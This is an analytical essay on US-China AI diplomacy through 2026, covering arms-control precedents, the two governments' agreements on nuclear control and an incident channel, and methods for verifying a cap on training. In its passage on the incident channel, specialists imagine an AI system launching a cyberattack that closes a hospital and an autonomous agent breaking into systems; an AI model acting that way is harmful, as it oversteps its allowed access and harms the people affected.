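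But how much a country loses by giving up a weapon is partly a matter of opinion, and framing may affect it. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could cover a large area, so a general could have argued for keeping them. Meselson and other scientists helped convince the White House that such weapons would do more for America's enemies than for America. The Soviet government considered much the same biology but chose to build a germ weapons industry. The American scientists appealed to the national interest and did not have to make Nixon value humanity above the nation, which seems a more promising model for people who want to restrain AI.

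The argument could also be circular, because anyone can call a weapon useless after a state has given it up. For germ weapons, at least, the French representative made that judgment in 1971, before the treaty opened for signature.

The ability to check compliance does not predict which states will sign an agreement. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no inspections, and they avoided deep cuts in carbon emissions that others could have measured fairly well. Checking does seem to affect whether states keep an agreement. Outsiders caught the Chinese CFC producers within several years, but it took a defector and the collapse of the Soviet Union to expose Biopreparat fully.

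Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that cooperation on a new technology is very hard at first because states are uncertain about its effects and have unequal abilities to exploit it. Cooperation gets easier as they learn more, but by then industries and habits have formed around the technology and limit what an agreement can achieve. CFCs partly fit this pattern, since governments acted decades after the chemicals came into use, when the science was clearer and new products could break the dependence on them. AI would be in the hard early phase, which is a reason to doubt that early agreement will be easier just because rivalry over AI is young.

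### How much ten cases can prove

Ten cases are too few to separate this many causes, and the cases are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change. The Cold War also shaped five of them, so one change in relations between Washington and Moscow could affect several cases at once.

One scholar compiled the list by looking for attempts to warn the world about threats to humanity. It therefore leaves out dangerous technologies that governments limited quietly and warnings that never attracted notice. It also leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States and Russia accepted international inspectors at military sites.

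Scholars also disagree about which cases succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, which conflicts with counting nonproliferation and nuclear winter as successes. If the germ weapons treaty also counts as a failure because of Soviet cheating, ozone is the only clear success left, which is too little evidence to support any theory.

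### The nearest match for AI

AI looks most like atomic energy in the 1940s. Both governments expect great military value from it, neither has a substitute, and a general limit would restrain the great powers themselves. These past cases suggest they will refuse such a limit, even if they come to believe the warnings.

Narrower agreements have better precedents. The United States and China could cooperate to keep the most dangerous systems away from everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. The protocol against criminals and terrorists that Bessent described in May 2026 is an agreement of this kind. It would not limit the race between the two countries, and other countries would probably want something in return, as they did in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

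The two governments could also renounce particular uses of AI that neither wants, as states did with germ weapons. Such promises are easy to make, but the Soviet case shows that they may achieve little without inspection. As in biology, peaceful and military AI research can look almost identical, and a small group can do much in secret. But the United States could survive being deceived about germ weapons because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state deceived about a decisive AI system might have no comparable deterrent, and both governments know this before they sign.

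The case that Belfield thought Sears had missed counts against this pessimism. In May 1972, six weeks after the germ weapons treaty opened for signature, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. Both militaries had wanted these defenses and spent heavily on them. But many officials had come to think that each new defense would only lead the other side to build more missiles, and satellites could detect the large radars that a national system required. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. So rivals can sometimes limit a technology of military value if they expect to gain little from an unlimited race and can watch each other.

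An inspected US-China limit on AI systems that both militaries wanted would be a second case of this kind, and much stronger evidence that high military value need not prevent agreement. Records showing that leaders accepted the limit mainly out of fear for humanity would support Sears over the view that states agree when they have little to lose. He would also be supported if Washington and Beijing spent years rejecting limits that were easy to check and required little sacrifice from either, because their fear of each other would explain the refusal better than anything they stood to lose.

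## How Washington and Beijing frame AI, and what they have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American officials also reported an understanding that humans should stay involved in other military decisions. None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Both governments kept treating AI as a contest while they negotiated, so the agreements give some idea of how far rivals can cooperate without changing their view of each other.

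### Counting words in official texts

Counts taken across whole documents are useful because individual quotations can be picked to suit an argument. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared laws, executive orders and strategy papers that the European Union, the United States and China issued from 2023 to 2025. They scored how often pairs of terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they never appear apart. They also mapped these links to find which terms connect the rest of the vocabulary.

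| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Terms with the most influential links | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labeling |
| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

In Guo and Zhang's reading, European officials certify AI as a product, Americans try to make it reliable in each industry, and Chinese officials manage its effect on social order. They call the result "structural incommensurability," meaning that governments use the same words while regulating different things. Negotiators could therefore sincerely agree on "AI safety" even though their governments would then do unrelated work.

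The American finding is based on very little text. "Robustness" falls within only 15 windows, the number a sliding 15-word window produces when a word occurs once. The Chinese link between safety and stability is based on about nine mentions of stability, while the European link between safety and health is based on at least 65 mentions of health. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked.

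Guo and Zhang go further and argue that the three powers cannot be competing over a single asset because they regulate different things. That does not follow, since rules about labeling chatbot output reveal little about what a defense ministry wants from AI, and Washington restricts China's access to the same kinds of chips that American laboratories use. Their finding that the powers regulate different things matters more for the incident channel, because Beijing might report a chatbot that spreads political rumors as a serious incident when Washington would consider its output protected speech.

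*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* deals with rivalry more directly, but all twenty-five texts it analyzes are American. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted passages from them under thirty codes and marked 1,135 as concerning risk, 383 threat and 255 an adversary. These are raw counts, so long reports weigh more than short statements.

The framing of AI depended heavily on the speaker's institution. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, about 44 percent of the coded passages were about militarization. A 2024 State Department statement described neither a threat nor a risk. Most scientific and technical groups described a danger to humanity, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statements Chinese scientists also signed. Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception. This pattern fits Sears's condition about who has influence at home,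 because the bodies that spoke of adversaries were closer to military decisions than the scientists were.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that the first Trump administration tended to frame AI in terms of threats and the Biden administration in terms of risks, but they had too few documents to be sure. Neither study extends to 2026, so the evidence on the current leaders is what they have said and put in writing.

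### From Lima to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first formal round in Geneva in May 2024. The first substantive agreement came in Lima in November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." An official Chinese summary included the same point. The presidents also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

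The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was easy for Washington, which had already adopted that policy in its 2022 nuclear review. It was probably a little harder for Beijing, because China had long resisted nuclear talks of any kind. But neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither offered a way to verify that it was keeping the promise.

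Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and again in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity." By September, both governments had added "respect" before "fairness and reciprocity."

The Beijing summit started a conversation about AI but settled little. Fudan University (2026) said the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stanford's DigiChina project consulted American specialists and others for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were more cautious about the new channels for consultation.

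### Two texts of the September agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The weekend before, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to work on the incident channel. A finance minister therefore led the American side on a subject that could involve nuclear command. This kept AI close to the talks both presidents cared about most, but it also left the channel vulnerable to the next quarrel over tariffs.

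Each government published its own account. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), most of which was reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account is a list of eight points in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout; no agreement on a new name |
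| Dialogue | The two countries "established" one on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed to establish one on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | An exchange "by November 2026" | A dialogue in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Related military matters | Trump advocated arms control talks with Russia and China | The two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication |

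The texts agree on nearly everything practical, and their disagreement over what to call the technology is mostly cosmetic. The Korea Times reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording," though the Chinese text continued to use "AI."

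The White House announced an agreement that Beijing declined to confirm, which is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials have described.

The military memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel. If an AI-driven cyberattack disabled a missile warning system, the two militaries would need to talk within minutes, and they have a poor record of talking in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

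### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In an interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways in the same sentence. He began by saying that a person must always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes," but then ruled out autonomy only "for major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

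These are very different rules. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's command. The first version would forbid firing this way, but the second probably would not. The second also depends on what counts as major. A single drone strike might not qualify, though a thousand drones choosing their own targets on the same night presumably would.

No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the Xinhua account, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. His call could cover weapons, but he did not mention them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best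 option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. By contrast, both governments had put the Lima statement in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not said how much a human must do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

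The American military also wants speed and scale. On September 30, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A strict rule on human involvement would therefore limit the speed and scale that both armed forces are trying to acquire. The understanding avoids imposing that limit by leaving its main terms undefined.

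### Whether the November round took place

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries would compare how they test models and discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command." A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

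Neither government appears to have announced a separate round, or any results from one, by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the presidents' meeting may have counted as the round. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit, though the Chinese reference to the next "dialogue" fits that reading less well. If the leaders' conversation was the November round, its result was the unwritten understanding on military decisions, and the exchange on testing had yet to begin.

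The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The State Department announced on November 12 that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Trump repeated that Xi was coming in an interview reported on December 5, according to Vesti's *Трамп*. It would be Trump and Xi's fifth meeting since Trump returned to office. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov is due to lead the Russian delegation. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for three-way talks in Shenzhen, but the AI dialogue and the incident channel include only the United States and China.

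### What the leaders say about the race

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said China took the same position. He had also called warnings of AI catastrophe a "hoax," according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

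By November he sounded more willing. Frudd quotes him saying that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." He also announced "joint guardrails" and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins." At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation," according to VOA. These remarks are consistent if he would accept a few rules negotiated with Xi but none from a world body. Judging by them, he would accept almost no rule that slows American companies.

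Bessent presented AI as a whole as a national race but tried to keep a small area outside it where the rivals could agree. He told his interviewer that the United States must stay ahead, that Chinese models were dangerous, and that the best defense against them was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. But he said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition."

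Xi's language is more cooperative. At the White House in September, he said China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. In the talks, he said the two countries compete but can cooperate even more, and that each should use its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. Li Yan reports these remarks in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* and adds her own complaint about stretching the concept of national security to cut off AI supply chains. Li directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security.

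Xi's appeals fall short of humanity securitization as Sears defined it. He named risks and asked for joint management, but he did not say that humanity's survival was at stake or propose extraordinary measures. The appeals also serve China's interests. China is behind in AI and wants foreign chips, so it gains from an argument against countries guarding themselves. The appeals may still be sincere, but Beijing has yet to offer a limit that would require China to give anything up.

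Sears expected the two narratives to compete until one prevailed. In 2026, both governments used the national narrative to justify building AI and milder language about shared risk to justify talking to each other. Doing both has been fairly easy so far because the talks have not affected what the laboratories build.

### How far the agreements reach

| Agreement | Who has described it | Level of AI authority | What they have left undefined |
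|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both governments, in writing | Third: a limit without inspection | How far AI may shape the warnings and advice a president receives |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | First; second if it produces a joint assessment | Agenda and participants |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, in writing | First | Which incidents count, who staffs it, whether anyone must warn or reply |
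| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | American officials | Third at most | "Major," the human's role, any means of checking |

Nothing the two countries have agreed reaches the fourth level, inspected limits. The third-level promises are also a smaller advance than their place on the scale suggests, because they cover only how the two countries use AI, not how they develop it.

Specialists disagree about what the channel is for. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to focus on accidents that hurt people or do real economic damage, according to VOA. His example is a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system launched without anyone intending it. Paul Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country, which could happen long before anyone is hurt. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks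 and research accidents. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it, so in those cases the two countries could use the channel only for accusations and denials.

If the threshold for using the channel is low, each government would regularly have to tell its main competitor about failures inside its best laboratories, but if it is high, they might not use the channel until the damage is public. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes.

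Reporters have compared the channel to the "red telephone," the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which also gave each side only a means of sending messages. In 1971 Washington and Moscow went further and signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The agreement needed no inspectors and did not stop either country from building missiles. Washington and Beijing could sign a similar agreement on AI without competing any less. Their failure to do so by December 2026 is therefore a better sign of how little they have agreed than the lack of a limit on training.

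### Cooperation where it costs little

Sears claimed that governments that see each other as the main danger do too little to reduce the danger they share, and nothing in the record since 2024 contradicts him. These agreements disprove only the crudest version of his view, that such governments cannot cooperate at all.

The record fits the explanation from the earlier cases equally well, that rivals agree when they have to give up little. The two governments renounced a use of AI that neither wanted, set up a channel that either can ignore, and kept the military rule vague enough for both to accept. Bessent came close to saying this outright when he remarked that the rule has nothing to do with competition. Both explanations predict these agreements, so the agreements are not evidence for one over the other.

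Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have come close to the most the relationship allows. His reason, which he gave at a panel discussion that VOA covered, is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much interest in a freeze. He still favors dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

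Li is more hopeful, although she starts from much the same diagnosis. She describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which louder calls to slow down make everyone speed up, because no one will pause alone. She sees the September dialogue as a way to start changing this. She wants the two countries to report incidents, set red lines for high-risk behavior, and gradually add joint research and common standards. She also argues that AI will not be winner-take-all. If both governments believed that, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, but Trump repeatedly says the opposite.

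McGuire's view fits the evidence to date better. Li's proposals would be worth trying even if McGuire is right, because incident reports and red lines for behavior would not require either country to stop competing. The first test may come when an American or Chinese company has an accident that the other government has not yet noticed. A prompt warning would embarrass the sender and might lose it a commercial advantage, and neither government has made that large a sacrifice so far.

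## Whether rivals could check each other's compliance

None of the promises Washington and Beijing have made about AI includes a way to check compliance. That matters little while the promises are easy to keep, but a limit on training would require a large sacrifice. In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it is confident that its rival will too, and the germ weapons treaty, which has no inspections, shows how little a signature guarantees. Inspected limits, the fourth level of AI authority, are therefore possible only if each country can see enough of the other's AI work without revealing too much of its own.

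### Why states refuse inspectors

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms, but they rarely do. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help a rival attack.

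In their model an agreement has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the risk of getting caught must outweigh the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a state will comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much more a cheating state gets from having the weapon than from being punished, and *k* is the cost of the program. *τ* must be higher if a program can succeed quickly or if the weapon would transform the balance of power, and many officials expect both to be true of AI.

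The security requirement sets a maximum for *τ*, because if inspectors learn too much, their government may prefer exploiting the information to keeping the agreement. When this maximum is below the minimum that transparency requires, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could watch a ship under construction for years. They failed to limit aircraft because a factory that built airliners could soon build bombers. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown how far its military stocks had run down. In the 1990s, Iraq kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but inspecting those sites would have helped the United States overthrow him.

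The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, and the final treaty allowed fewer inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So the trade-off depends partly on what leaders believe about it, which leaves some room for Sears's theory.

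### What an inspector would learn about AI

The same AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. In that respect they are more like interwar aircraft factories, which could build civilian or military planes, than like battleships. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a country has, what the declared ones are being used for, and whether it is hiding any others.

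Counting a country's chips would show its rivals how fast it could race if the agreement collapsed. The location of a large data center is seldom secret, but a visit would also reveal its power supply, cooling and security, which would help an attacker. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes consultants' warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading sites for months. Checking what the chips are doing could expose code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with access could copy. Searching for hidden chips could require access to military bases, raising a problem similar to the dispute over inspectors' access to Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq.

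Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety would accept nearly all of this exposure. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), their paper, proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of computing use. AI companies already log most of this, so the method needs no new technology. Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection that rivals would steal trade secrets by arguing that states can steal them anyway, through hackers, bribed employees and tampered hardware.

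That reply is only partly convincing, because an inspector would get a complete and current picture, while a spy usually gets fragments. China would learn more from the exchange because the American companies are ahead, so advocates of primacy would be the first to object. Beijing, in turn, would have to let Americans read the messages of companies that work closely with the Chinese state. Choussat and Khoja also point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but counting a warhead does not reveal how to build a better one.

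### The main methods

Most other proposals try to learn less. They combine several methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | New chips that never reach a declared site | Size of the chip stock, buyers | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| Data center inspection | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | Layout, security, types of chip | Could start at once if governments allowed it |
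| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Little from satellites; industrial activity from electricity records | Good above about 10 megawatts, poor below |
| Power meters at declared sites | Undeclared training | Possibly clues about the model | Works in simulation |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location or activity | Little or a great deal, depending on design | Not yet secure against a determined state |
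| Checks on declared training | False descriptions of a training run | Code and data, unless sealed equipment does the checking | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations | Whatever people know | Available, but of uncertain reliability |

Chip accounting works because so few companies can make advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of them, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. China's effort to make its own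 chips makes accounting harder, because foreigners would have to monitor factories that Beijing regards as strategic.

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and install cameras there, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this could begin immediately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors protect trade secrets by opening only a few randomly chosen racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

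Analysts find data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Researchers also use building permits and company documents, which makes an open society easier to watch than a closed one and gives the United States more reason than China to insist on inspectors.

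Power meters could show whether a declared site is training a model when it claims only to be serving customers. Chips that train a model together work in synchronized steps, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not disguise, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The paper also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing power for the same result. Readings from a fast meter could also help spies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes spies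 studying a site's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about the work inside.

Other methods examine the computation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that log their own activity and taps that record data passing between chips. A trusted cluster could also repeat parts of a declared training run to check whether it gets the same result. If both governments examined and sealed that cluster, it could reveal only whether the declaration was true, much like the missile sensor of 1987. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. A rival would also have to trust chips designed by American companies.

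Whistleblower programs and interviews can be used sooner than methods that need new equipment. A large secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might reveal it, though they are probably less likely to do so where they could be imprisoned for it.

### How long a secret training run would take

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^27 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four set a cap on training and two of those four use this figure. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. A cheat with 100,000 hidden chips would need

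10^27 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

A site with 10,000 chips would be easier to hide than the larger one, but it would take about 7.9 years to finish the run, which is too slow to matter if nothing else changed. The larger site would draw about 100 megawatts and be difficult to hide for the length of its run.

Better algorithms and data quickly reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Other estimates range from about 3, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), to 60, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

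A cheat with few chips may finish sooner by waiting for these improvements before starting. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a run on 10,000 chips that starts after *t* years finishes *t* + 7.9/*g*^*t* years from now. The last column below uses the starting date that gives the earliest finish.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run on 100,000 chips, starting in a year | Run on 10,000 chips, starting in a year | Earliest finish on 10,000 chips, including the wait |
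|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 times | 145 days | 4.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 29 days | 289 days | 1.7 years |
| 50 times | 6 days | 58 days | 1.1 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that a site near the limit of satellite detection could produce the forbidden model in under two years. A cap of 10^27 operations would therefore have to fall over time to keep preventing the same abilities. One of the four proposals with a cap already sets it at 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could exceed in 29 days.

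Training efficiency might improve more slowly under an agreement. Epoch AI suggests that some measured gains appear only in very large training runs, so a small secret site could not exploit them. If both countries stopped experimenting at that scale, they would also discover fewer improvements. An agreement could restrict research on efficiency too, but inspectors would then have to read what researchers write, which would reveal more than most other kinds of inspection.

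### Detection time and breakout time

An inspection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Inspectors who visit every three months would probably interrupt a 289-day training run, but they could miss a 29-day one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, in which the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the follower starts a secret program on the first day and the leader stays paused, the follower catches up in 12 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months after 12 months of compliance and 5.7 months after 24, even though neither country's AI had improved before the cheating began.

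Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. In the main example, which uses illustrative values, each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from a breakout that succeeds. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret program, and *w* the months available to respond. The program escapes detection with probability e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if

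2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*), which requires *mw* ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring costs 27*m*, and neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 0.056. At that level, deterrence requires a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, which ends the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. Even the extended agreement would be shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case.

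The exact dates are unreliable because Gan had no evidence for the payoffs. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. An agreement could also slow this growth by capping production. But the model shows that an inspection system good enough in its first year may not be good enough in its third. More evenly matched rivals also have less time. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the assumed cost.

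In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without stopping most secret programs. On the first day, the minimum monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would still let 68 percent of them succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent would require *m* = 0.19, more than three times what the countries would pay for. A government that regards defeat as the end of the nation would probably insist on 10 percent.

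A state could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centers. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. On the assumptions above, it could complete 10^27 operations in 19 days. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data center took about four months. Notice would help if the country still had to build a data center, but a country that already had the chips could simply ignore the treaty.

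A country that openly broke the agreement first might gain only a small head start, because the other could restart its own data centers the same day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time verification would leave a cheat perhaps only hours to do something decisive. This is reassuring if the two countries have similar data centers and models, but if one is well ahead, the other may not be able to respond in time even if it learns of the breakout immediately. Inspectors could make an open breakout take longer by keeping some chips switched off or limiting how fast chips exchange data, though this would also limit ordinary customers' use of them.

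### What the checks could miss

Skeptics point out that a government could copy its best models before inspectors arrived, and counting chips would not reveal the copies. A copied model is no more capable than the original, and running it for millions of users still takes many chips. But the government could improve it with further training, which usually takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans further training above 10^23 operations. A hundred chips in a shipping container could exceed that limit in 29 days. To prevent this, the draft would move nearly all AI chips to monitored sites and regulate groups larger than 16 H100s. If this worked, a cheating government would have few chips to use, but finding existing groups that small would be extremely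 difficult.

Governments could also hide sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that searching empty buildings, however many, cannot prove that no secret site exists, although finding one would prove a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works to conceal them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a seabed site with 100,000 chips is technically feasible, though repairs would be very hard. Mines or ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to use.

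The best reply is that cheating gets harder over time. If inspectors track every new chip, a country that cheats has to rely on chips it hid before the agreement began. Those chips will break down and become outdated, and every month gives an engineer another chance to reveal the secret. But this argument depends on hardware aging faster than algorithms improve, and Epoch AI's best guess is that it doesn't. Chip accounting would therefore work best if it started years before any limit took effect, while most of the chips that will matter do not yet exist.

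The hardest objection concerns inference (the use of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes). Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power on those attempts, which from outside look like a model serving customers. It may also lack the steady rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' detector relies on. A laboratory could also set thousands of AI agents to work on research without starting a large training run. Epoch AI notes that models improved markedly in the year before its early 2026 article without much growth in training computation, so a cap on training alone could miss much of the progress.

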